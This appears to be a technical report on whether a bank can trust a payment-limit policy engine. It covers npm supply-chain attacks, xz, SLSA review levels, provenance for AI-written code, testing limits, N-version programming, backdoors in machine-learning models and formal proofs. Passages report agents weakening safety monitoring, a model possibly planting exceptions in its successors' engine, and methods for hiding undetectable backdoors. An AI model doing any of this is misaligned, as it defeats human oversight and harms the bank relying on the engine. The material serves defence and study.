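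Less than six minutes after the first malicious commit, someone posted a warning from the maintainer's account: "Do not merge or publish until the repository and credentials are investigated." The owner and the intruder were probably using the account at the same time, so no one could have told them apart by the account name. About 27 minutes after the warning, the project's release workflow published the malicious version with genuine provenance.

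GitHub lets administrators reject unsigned commits on a branch. That rule would have blocked the unsigned commits that carried the release. It probably wouldn't have stopped the attacker, who had already produced commits with GitHub's signature and could have produced the rest the same way.

### A package for AI agents

In September an attacker used the same approach on @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, a package closer to the position of a policy engine. It is a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI agents to tools. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security firm CloudSEK.

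An attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. They changed three lines so that any change to the main branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. One malicious version was the latest release for about 36 minutes. It gave the attacker remote control of a machine once somebody started the server. Its provenance is valid and correctly identifies the attacker's commit. CloudSEK found no software flaw behind the attack: "Every action in this report is an authorised action taken with a stolen key."

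CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes what triggers a release. In this case, it would have given the maintainer at least 14 minutes' notice if it had gone somewhere the intruder couldn't delete it.

### Publishing under an abandoned name

A repository's name can also pass to a stranger without theft. With npm's trusted publishing, a maintainer specifies which GitHub repository and workflow may release a package. npm stored the repository's name, such as pay/engine. GitHub gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both in the workflow's identity token, but npm didn't check them.

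If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, its old name could become available. Anyone could then register that name, add a workflow file with the right filename, and publish new versions of the package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed in this way and carried out the whole attack on a package of their own. Such a release has valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Since that repository has the name customers expect, comparing names would not reveal the change of owner.

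GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A publishing arrangement now expires if nobody uses it within 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether this also covers arrangements already in use, and nobody knows whether an attacker exploited the flaw. GitHub (2026) had already announced in April that it would add the permanent numbers to the main identity field for workflows that log in to cloud services. That change is automatic for repositories created after 18 June. The bank should identify the engine's repository by its number as well as its name.

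### The xz backdoor

In each of these cases the attacker acted as someone else, or could have. The backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool in almost every Linux system, was different. A contributor called Jia Tan worked on the tool for more than two years, won the trust of its overworked maintainer, and became a co-maintainer. Jia Tan then released two versions with hidden code that could let the attacker into some Linux servers through their remote login software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins had become slightly slow.

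The name on the releases, the account and the signature all correctly identified the project's co-maintainer, Jia Tan, and no one had stolen the account or key. Jia Tan's long record of useful work was part of the attack. Many researchers believe the name was invented, perhaps by a group, but a passport check would have given little protection, because people using their real names can also plant backdoors.

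### SLSA's source track

The source track of SLSA, the framework behind the build levels, mainly covers how a change got into the project. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels, each including those below it.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses a version control system such as Git |
| 2 | The hosting platform preserves the history and records how each version came about |
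| 3 | The platform enforces the project's own rules on protected branches |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on those branches |

From level 2, the platform issues a record called source provenance whenever a protected branch changes. The record includes the time of the change, the account that made it and the rules in force. Because the platform creates the record, a false name typed into Git does not affect it. The claims do not cover code from before the project adopted the level. If someone turns a rule off, the claims have to start again from a later version.

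At level 4, the two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must approve the final version, so nobody can get a harmless draft approved and then add a line. An approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another.

This would have made the keyv and MCP attacks harder, because one stolen account would not have been enough to change the main branch. If that account had the power to suspend the rule, the records should at least have shown a gap. But many open-source projects have only one maintainer, who can't reach level 4 alone.

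The rule also protects only the branches it covers. In June 2026, an attacker with a maintainer's account released more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages from short-lived branches, using a counterfeit release workflow. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attacker never touched the protected main branch, and the packages had valid provenance. Customers therefore need to reject releases from any branch other than main.

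A second person can also check the release itself. Adventures in Nodeland, a software developer's blog, proposes that no maintainer should be able to act alone in publishing any of the most popular 0.1% of packages. npm already lets maintainers hold a release for approval, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that maintainers can now approve a held release only after a malware scan. The scan is unlikely to flag an extra payment rule as malware.

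### Two approvals and one intention

A reviewer can approve a harmful change by failing to understand it or by knowingly letting it through. SLSA uses approval by two authorised people as an approximation of an organisation's intent, which it acknowledges is hard to define. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, an earlier draft, excludes collusion between two trusted people from its scope. It also excludes producers who intend harm, such as someone who buys a popular browser extension and makes it mine bitcoin on users' computers.

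Two-person review might have stopped the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan would have had to get each change past the other maintainer. But the attacker hid most of the harmful code in binary files that looked like test data. SLSA requires platforms to show changes to text files in readable form and only recommends something similar for other files. A reviewer who opened the binary files would have seen meaningless bytes, as they would expect from test data. Another part of the attack appeared only in the release archives, so a review of the public repository could not have found it.

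The records identify two accounts, and one person may control both. In the xz case, several otherwise unknown accounts pressed the maintainer to accept help, and many researchers suspect that they belonged to the same operation. A bank that relies on two-person review should find out whether the reviewers work for different employers, or at least have known, separate histories. It could also appoint its own reviewer.

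### Code that a model wrote

Google reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, and that about 88% of changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) reports that in April Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and engineers approved it. Neither figure measures how carefully anyone read the code, and steering could mean redesigning a function or typing a single sentence.

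An ordinary commit doesn't show who wrote the code either. If an engineer asks a model to write the payment rule and commits the result, the name, account and key are all the engineer's, and the commit doesn't have to mention the model. Conversely, the IronWorm malware credited its own changes to Claude.

Kainan and Hershman, who work at JFrog, propose a signed record that links each commit to the AI sessions behind it.

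1. Software attached to the coding tool logs each session, including the prompts, the model's replies and its use of other tools.
2. It stores the logs and its signing key where the AI agent can't reach them.
3. When the commit is ready, it signs an in-toto statement about that commit. The statement contains the digests of the session logs, the name of an accountable owner and, if known, the models and the human reviewers.
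4. Before the code is merged or released, a gate checks the signature and the digests. If the record is missing, it blocks the change.

If someone later found the hidden line in the engine, an investigator could start from the commit and read the conversation that produced it. An instruction to add the line might be in the engineer's prompt or in a web page the agent had read, and Git's history would not show either one.

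Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that sessions the logging software did not capture will be missing, so a developer could ask a chatbot on a private phone and type in the answer without leaving a record. Model names are optional and come from the coding tool. In the paper's example of a developer working with an agent, one person is both owner and reviewer and so would not count as two people under SLSA's level 4. The paper presents a design and reports no results from using it. It suggests adding Agent Trace, a draft format for recording the authorship of individual lines.

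The gate in this design is a policy engine, and Kainan and Hershman count it as trusted code. If a company ran the gate on the payment-limit engine's software, a new version with a hidden exception could approve the record of its own creation. The company should therefore use the previous version, or a separate engine, to check the change.

### When a model drafts its successors' engine

An AI model might draft the next version of an engine that will later decide what the model's successors may do. When the author is human, knowing who it is gives customers someone to question and some idea of that person's motives. Knowing which model wrote the engine is less useful, because asking the model after the session why it wrote a line produces new text that may have little to do with how the line came about.

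Motives are even harder to prove. Researchers disagree about whether today's models have anything like an interest in their successors' freedom, but there is reason to be careful even if they have none, because an attacker may have planted an instruction in something the model read, or training may have left it with habits that its developers don't know about. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while following routine instructions.

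SLSA's definitions offer a reasonable way to handle such a draft. A "trusted person" has to be human. A "trusted robot" is an automated program whose identity and code no single party can influence, and a project may exempt it from review. A coding agent hardly fits that description, since whoever writes the prompt influences its output. It is safest to treat the model as an outside contributor and require two people to approve its work, one of whom can be the engineer who prompted it.

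Authorship would then mean that two named people had accepted responsibility for the code, whether a person or a model wrote it. The bank could hold them to account, but their sign-off is weak evidence about the code unless they have read it. If both reviewers ask the model that wrote a change to explain it, they may both miss whatever the explanation omits. The payment-limit engine is short enough to read without a model's help. For a larger engine, the reviewers could use a model from a different developer, though two models trained on similar data may miss the same problems.

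## Can testing show that an engine is honest?

If the reviewers miss the hidden line in the source, the bank can still run the engine and check its answers. This requires only a copy of the program. Testing is good at finding ordinary mistakes, but whether it finds a planted exception depends on how the tester chooses the inputs.

### The arithmetic of random tests

Suppose the engine mishandles a fraction q of all inputs, and a tester draws N inputs at random. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − q, so the chance that at least one test catches it is

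1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a thousand, 1,000 tests find the fault 63% of the time and 5,000 tests find it 99.3% of the time.

The formula also gives an upper limit on q after N clean tests in a row, since a large q would make that result unlikely. Setting (1 − q)^N equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a thousand clean tests, we can therefore be 95% confident that q is at most about 0.3%. After a billion, the limit is about three in a billion.

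The policy check in Beshane's prototype took about a microsecond, so a billion tests of a simple rule engine may take only a quarter of an hour. Most critical software is much slower to test. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot feasibly measure how reliable such software is. Showing that a flight controller fails less than once in a billion hours, for example, would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine.

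Suppose the secret payee reference in E*, the engine with the hidden line, consists of 64 random bits. Only one of the 2^64 possible references (about 18 billion billion) triggers the exception. A billion random tests have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of hitting it. At a million tests a second, the tester would need about 400,000 years for an even chance. Even then, a hit would reveal the exception only if the amount was above 1,000, because the honest engine allows smaller payments too.

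The bound from a billion clean tests is still correct, since E* mishandles fewer than three inputs in a billion. But the bound applies to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them, and whoever planted the line will choose the input deliberately. The bank would need a formal proof to rule out an exception for any input.

### Targeted tests, coverage and the binary

Testers usually do better by choosing inputs where mistakes are likely, such as a payment of exactly 1,000, one of 1,000.01, a negative amount or a request with a missing field. A test at exactly $500 would have exposed the error in AWS's refund rule. Such tests might also find a carelessly chosen secret, like the reference "TEST", but not one made of 64 random bits.

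Coverage measurement records which instructions run during tests. After a billion ordinary payments, the instructions in E* that allow the secret payment would still not have run, and the tester could investigate what triggers them. The tester has to measure the binary, because the published source doesn't contain the hidden line and might show full coverage. This method works best on small engines, because large programs always contain code that ordinary tests never reach, such as error handling. An attacker can also avoid a separate branch by having the engine calculate its limit with a formula that gives 1,000 for ordinary references and an enormous number for the secret one. Every instruction would then run in every test, so coverage measurement would not reveal the secret payment.

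A fuzzer is a program that generates test inputs and keeps those that reach new code. If E* compares the reference one byte at a time, each correct byte reaches new code, so the fuzzer needs at most 256 attempts for each of the eight bytes, or 2,048 in total. If E* compares all 64 bits at once, a partly correct guess reaches no new code, so the fuzzer cannot build on it.

Someone who reads the binary can find the comparison and copy the secret value into a test. The attacker can prevent this by storing only a digest of the secret, but the reader will still see that the engine examines the payee reference, which an engine that only limits amounts does not need to do. Reading the binary is probably the best of these methods for a short rule engine, but it takes a specialist and quickly becomes impractical as the program grows.

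### Comparison with a second engine

A tester also has to know the right answer to each test. In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to a second, independently written engine and investigates every disagreement, so nobody has to work out a billion answers by hand. But this does not make the tester any more likely to try the secret reference.

Comparing the engines is much more useful while they are in service, because the attacker then supplies the input. Suppose the enforcement point releases a payment only if both engines allow it. When the request for 80,000 arrives with the secret reference, E* allows it but the second engine denies it, so the enforcement point does not release the payment.

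Engineers have long built safety systems this way. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

An attacker can defeat the pair of payment engines only by getting both to allow the same forbidden payment. This is hard if different companies write the engines, but easy if both use the libdecimal library and the attacker alters it to read 80,000 as 80. Accidental errors are a separate problem, because people who have never met can make the same mistake.

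### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs also fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests to be included.

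Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared each version's 241 output values with those of a carefully checked reference program. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

However, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened on only about 126. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. The statistical test gave a score of 100.51, and any score above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% level.

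About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail with rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. Choosing programmers with different backgrounds didn't solve the problem, since the one with the most real-time experience shared several faults with others.

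The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence model predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to statements about it that the two researchers considered inaccurate.

### Second engines written by AI

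A second engine used to require a second team, but AI coding agents can now write one cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment with the original specification. Five agent systems and 23 models produced 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the acceptance tests.

| | 1986 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
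| Authors | Students | AI coding agents |
| Accepted programs | 27 | 48 |
| Random tests | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tests that two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

The AI-written programs also failed together far more often than would be expected by chance, even when they came from different agents or used different languages. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which Knight and Leveson had considered sound. If Ron and colleagues are right, rewriting the unclear passages would help more than adding another model.

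Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three deciding by majority vote failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of what independence would have allowed. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

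These experiments measured unintentional mistakes, so a bank that wants protection against a planted exception should also ask who controlled each agent and what it read. One attacker's instruction could reach several agents.

### The experiment with Open Policy Agent and Cedar

Wang and colleagues tested their checking stage, which verifies an engine's inputs but does not repeat its decision, with two real policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar. They ran 72 scenarios, involving payments and the removal of team members, through each engine, which gave 144 records. They then compared the stage's answers with those of a separately written reference program.

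| Outcome class | Records | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 111 | The result matched the scenario's expected result |
| Pass before the engine ran | 24 | The software stopped a bad input early, as expected |
| Unsupported | 5 | The case was outside what the setup could handle |
| Not claimed | 2 | The case concerned a property that the study makes no claim about |
| Limit of the trusted list | 2 | The case depended on the list of required policies being complete |
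| Fail or blocked | 0 | |

A "pass" usually meant a correct refusal or an expected "undecided". The stage admitted only ten requests, six in the "pass" class and four in the last two classes before "fail or blocked", where the study claims no assurance. The scenarios therefore test the refusal of bad requests much more than the handling of good ones. Even if the 72 scenarios had been a random sample of real requests, the absence of failures would only put an upper bound of about 4% on the error rate.

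The study's earlier rounds are more informative than its final score. The first version seemed consistent on the scenarios its developers had prepared, but a reviewer who set out to break it found 15 requests that the stage admitted and the reference forbade. The second version fixed those errors, but another review found other requests that it wrongly admitted. The third version did not enforce a required identifier, so the team added five scenarios with malformed identifiers, bringing the total to 72. The reviews were separate from development but part of the same project, and language models did some of the reviewing under the researchers' direction.

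The stage and its reference shared the missing-field defect because both programs contained the same natural mistake, as the students' programs did with angles. The rules require every request to contain a field called target_member, with the empty value "null" for payments. Both programs read this field with Python's get function, which gives the same result for a missing field as for an empty one.

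The simulated faulty engine allowed the payment, and the checking stage let it through. The reference, which does evaluate the limit, forbade it. Wang and colleagues had deliberately left the amount check to the engine so that the stage's results would not depend on repeating the engine's work. That makes sense for their research question, but a bank worried about E* needs the second evaluation. It has to run during the live decision, because a reference used only for testing cannot stop a payment.

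The archive that the final reviewer received did not contain the two engines' binaries, so the reviewer could rerun the checking stage and the reference on the engines' saved answers but could not confirm that those engines had given the answers. The project recorded the engines' versions and digests, so someone could look for the same releases and repeat the runs. As with replay of recorded decisions, later reviewers can check much more if someone keeps the exact program as well as its output.

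### Evaluators that are trained models

These methods are much weaker when the evaluator is a trained model such as Llama Guard. A digest identifies the model's exact weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, but there is no readable source code to review. Coverage is also of little use, because most ordinary models perform nearly the same calculations on every input.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical inspection can find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The bank sees nothing unusual when it tests the model on ordinary applications.

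Their first construction works on any classifier. The company adds a small program that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the program replaces the classifier's answer with the one the company wants. Without the signing key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography makes the same assumption. However, someone who examines the model's internals might notice the signature checker.

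The second construction hides the backdoor from a person who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network whose single hidden layer starts from random numbers. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed training method exactly but draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern in it. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the effect of every unit in the layer, which reverses the decision. An inspector could distinguish these numbers from truly random ones only by solving a mathematical problem about lattices that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer, and several post-quantum standards rely on related problems.

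A buyer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them. This works if the trainer only provides computing power, but not if it also chooses how to train the model. Further training by the buyer may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged.

### What researchers have found since 2022

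A later paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), reports that someone without the key to the lattice construction can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work even better than those the key provides. The backdoor is still hidden, but it gives its owner no special power.

Bogdanov and colleagues built a stronger backdoor for networks with many layers. Anyone with the key can take any input and produce a very different one that gets nearly the same output. Nobody without the key can do this efficiently. Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector could hardly tell the altered model from an honest one. The proof requires that the first layer compress the input using fixed random numbers, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a fixed range.

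*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 approach to modern image classifiers. In one test on pictures of blood cells, the trigger made the altered model choose the attacker's preferred answer 96% of the time, compared with 19% for a clean model. Both models were 98% accurate on ordinary pictures. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that a common detector, Neural Cleanse, can miss a trigger spread across the whole input because it searches for an unusually small change that pushes inputs into one category.

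None of these results proves that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in Llama Guard. One earlier result does cover language models, but it relies on a cryptographic technique that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. However, no known test can show that a model like Llama Guard has no backdoor.

Defenders have a better chance if the attacker could only tamper with the labels in the training data. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the model must learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many such examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which usually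 come from deliberate attack exercises or past incidents. The result also doesn't cover a supplier who controls the weights or the randomness of training, which is the case the bank should worry about most.

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The program receives only random-looking numbers, so an error planted at one particular x rarely matters. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

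The method works because addition connects the answer for one input to the answers for random others. The 2024 paper proves similar results when the correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions. Nobody has shown that "does this email break our policy?" has such a structure. Adding a little noise to the input and averaging the answers is not enough, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for every input near the chosen one.

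A company that needs a classifier can at least limit what a backdoor could do. If readable rules set the payment limit and the classifier can only add denials, someone who triggers the backdoor cannot get a payment of 80,000 approved. They could still get approval for anything that only the classifier was meant to stop, such as a payment of 900 for a fraudulent invoice.

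## Can a formal proof show that an engine is honest?

If an engine exempts one secret payee reference of 64 random bits from its payment limit, a billion random tests will almost certainly miss the exemption. A formal proof can rule it out because the proof covers every possible input. However, each proof concerns one stated property of one exact object, so a supplier can truthfully advertise a "formally verified" engine even if the proof covers neither the payment limit nor the file on the server.

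### The parts of a machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof needs a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and a mathematical description of the program. The description can be the code itself or a model, which is a simpler version written in a language designed for proofs. The proof is a series of logical steps showing that the program, as described, meets the specification.

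People and AI systems write such proofs with proof assistants, software such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). A small part of the assistant, the kernel, checks every step against a few basic rules of logic. Programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

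Nobody has to read the steps of a formal proof, because a checker can verify them. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with roughly 17 million lines, and Lean's developers confirmed it with their checker the next day. The bank would likewise need to read only the specification and the definitions it uses, and then run the checker.

### A specification for the payment-limit engine

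The declared policy fits in two lines:

for every payment p and policy P:

- decide(p, P) = ALLOW if p.amount ≤ P.limit
- decide(p, P) = DENY otherwise

Both lines are necessary. Without the first, an engine that denies everything would pass, and without the second, so would one that allows everything.

The proof for the published source has two cases, one for each outcome of the program's comparison. If the amount is within the limit, the program returns ALLOW, as the first line requires. If not, it returns DENY, as the second line requires. Every payment falls into one of these cases, so the proof is complete.

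E*, the engine with the hidden line, has a third case.

| Case | What the engine has checked | Decision | Does the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret reference | Nothing about the amount | ALLOW | No |
| Other reference, amount within the limit | amount ≤ limit | ALLOW | Yes |
| Other reference, amount above the limit | amount > limit | DENY | Yes |

In the first case, the prover has to show that the amount is within the limit, given only that the reference is the secret one. This doesn't follow, so the proof fails. An automatic solver could also copy the secret value from the program's comparison and produce a counterexample, such as a payment of 80,000 with that reference.

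If the attacker had stored only a digest of the secret, the solver probably couldn't find the reference. But the proof would still fail, because completing it would require showing that no reference has that digest, and the secret one does. Unlike testing, a proof attempt can reveal the unproven case without finding the secret input.

A classifier such as Llama Guard is much harder to verify, because nobody has written a precise specification of "unsafe". But if the classifier can only add denials, the bank can prove properties of the rules around it. The prover can show that the engine never allows a payment above the limit, whatever the classifier outputs.

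### Rice's theorem

No program can inspect every engine and correctly report whether it is honest. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can correctly answer a question about the behaviour of every other program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

A variant of the payment engine shows why. Take any program M and build this engine around it:

```
decide(payment, policy):
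    n = payment.payee_reference, read as a whole number
    run M for at most n steps
    if M has finished: return ALLOW
    if payment.amount <= policy.limit: return ALLOW
    return DENY
```

This engine is honest if M never finishes. But if M finishes after five million steps, for example, the engine lets through any payment with a reference of 5,000,000 or more. We could therefore use a perfect honesty detector to determine whether M ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every M.

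The argument assumes that references can be any length. With 64-bit references, a tester could in principle try them all, but not in a practical amount of time.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but a method that sometimes gives no answer can still be useful, and it may still be possible to prove that a particular engine is honest. The bank can reject any engine that comes without a valid proof. It will then reject some honest engines, but an honest supplier can usually avoid this by writing the engine in a simple way.

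A language can also be so limited that the theorem does not apply to programs written in it. Cedar's designers limited their policy language in this way. Their tools translate two sets of policies into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't. If there is none, the sets are equivalent. Given AWS's faulty refund rule and a correct version, the solver should return a request for a refund of exactly $500.

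### How AWS verified Cedar

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how they verified the engine that evaluates these policies. They wrote a model of it in Lean and proved seven properties of the model:

- The engine denies a request if any forbid policy matches it.
- The engine denies a request if no permit policy matches it.
- If the engine allows a request, some permit policy matched it.
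- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- To save time, the engine can skip policies that are irrelevant to a request without changing the decision.
- A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a user.
- Every function finishes.

The first property, that a forbid rule overrides a permit, applies only to policies that evaluate without error, because Cedar ignores any policy that causes one. A forbid policy with a misspelt field name might therefore forbid nothing, and the theorem would still be true because the policy never matched. The validator is meant to catch such mistakes, so the guarantee is useful only to people who run it.

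The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714. Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, including one that kept the validator from ever finishing on certain inputs. Random testing had missed that bug because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

AWS ships a separate program, written in 15,693 lines of Rust. The team uses testing to check that it matches the model. Every day, a computer generates millions of policies and requests, sends them to both versions, and reports any disagreement. These comparisons and related tests of the Rust code found 21 bugs. In one case, the two versions disagreed about which network addresses were valid.

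The proofs are therefore about the Lean model, and only tests connect them to the Rust code. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the tests missed. One was in the Rust version of the "in" operation, which decides, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. Another let the engine accept an invalid decimal number, and the tests missed it because the input that triggered it was too hard to generate. These bugs were accidental, but if someone deliberately added a line to the Rust code that was triggered only by a secret 64-bit value, the proofs would remain valid and the daily tests would almost certainly keep passing.

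AWS could have shipped the Lean version, but the team preferred Rust because Lean has fewer developers and libraries, and because Lean programs compile through C code that is hard to debug. The Lean model was fast enough to ship, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision in tests compared with 10 for the Rust engine. A cautious company could therefore run both and release a payment only if they agree. Both versions would still depend on the Rust parser, which reads the text of a policy, because the Lean model has no parser.

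### Verified compilers

Even a proof about the real source code does not cover the compiler, which may contain bugs or hidden code. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert is a C compiler written and verified in Rocq. Its main theorem is, roughly, that the compiled program does only what the source program allows. If the bank has a proof that the engine's C source obeys the payment limit, compiling it with CompCert extends the guarantee to the assembly code. The theorem does not cover the usual tools that then turn the assembly code into a finished file.

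Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Verification went further for CakeML, a compiler for a language in the ML family, than for CompCert. CakeML's developers proved it correct down to machine code, then ran it on its own source inside a proof assistant. This produced a theorem about the compiler's own binary, so a user doesn't have to trust the earlier compilers used to build it.

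### Proofs about the binary

The other approach is to compile with any tool and then prove that the binary matches its source. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel whose developers first proved that its C code matched a specification. They later extended the proof to the compiled binary. Software translated the machine instructions into logic, and automatic solvers checked that each function did the same as its C source. A compilation mistake would have caused a mismatch, so the developers could use an ordinary compiler without trusting it.

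George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s, in which the supplier sends a proof with the program. For the payment-limit engine it would work like this:

1. The bank chooses the specification and a formal description of the processor's instructions.
2. The supplier sends the compiled engine with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The bank's own software reads the engine's instructions and works out the exact statement that needs a proof.
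4. The bank's checker confirms that the supplier's proof establishes that statement.

If the supplier sends E* with the proof for E, step 3 produces a different statement, which the proof does not prove. The bank does not need to know anything about the engine's authors, source code or compiler. Necula and Lee's early examples were small network traffic filters and mostly proved memory safety, but the method also works for a payment limit.

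Researchers have recently proved properties of much larger binaries. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system. Their theorem covers the kernel and several programs together. It applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel and its disk image, so a reader does not have to trust the build tools. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A similar theorem for the payment-limit engine could guarantee that a request for 80,000 produces DENY or an error and never ALLOW.

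A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the xv6 theorem, because the theorem restricts output without requiring any. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that it is easy to run the system and see that it responds. The bank would want the same quick check on its engine.

### The file and its behaviour

Proof-carrying code does not show which file is running on someone else's server. *Build-Authorized Evidence for Opaque Calls* (Yi, 2026) separates the identity of a build from the truth of a claim about it, using an example from compilers. A compiler can skip a repeated memory read after calling a library function only if the function leaves that memory unchanged. Often the compiler cannot inspect the function's code and has to rely on someone's statement that the function leaves the memory unchanged.

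Yi's system accepts such a statement only for the exact library file, calling code and tools that it names. The statement therefore doesn't cover a replacement library with the same function name. The authentication code and the digests establish where the statement came from and what it applies to, but the system still relies on the issuer being right.

For one limited kind of code, Yi replaces the issuer's word with a checker that accepts only instructions that cannot change the memory in question. Yi proved in Rocq that this rule is safe, but did not prove that the C++ checker follows it. Cedar has much the same gap between its Lean model and its Rust code.

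The bank's argument also has two premises:

- The server runs the file with digest a41c.
- The file with digest a41c obeys the payment limit.

A hardware report can support the first claim, and a proof about the binary can support the second. If the report is for E* but the proof is for E, both can be valid without giving the bank any reason to believe that the payment was within the limit.

### What proofs cost in 2026

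Until recently, the main objection to formal verification was its cost. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Proofs written with AI systems are much longer but cost far less to produce.

| Project | Subject of the proof | Lines of proof | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
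| seL4 | Kernel with 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | People |
| xv6 | Kernel with 8,725 machine instructions, and some programs | 1.6 million | AI agents directed by two researchers |
| Signal | Encryption code in a compiled library | 6.5 million | AI agents directed by Google DeepMind |
| Open-source libraries | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | 180 million | Claude |

The xv6 project took 102 days, including the time to develop its methods. The agents needed a lot of guidance, and the researchers' instructions to them were about three times as long as the paper. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents in that project marked one percent of the code for people to review. According to Inc. Russia, an American university team separately used AI to verify Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500,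 a job that had previously taken three specialists five months.

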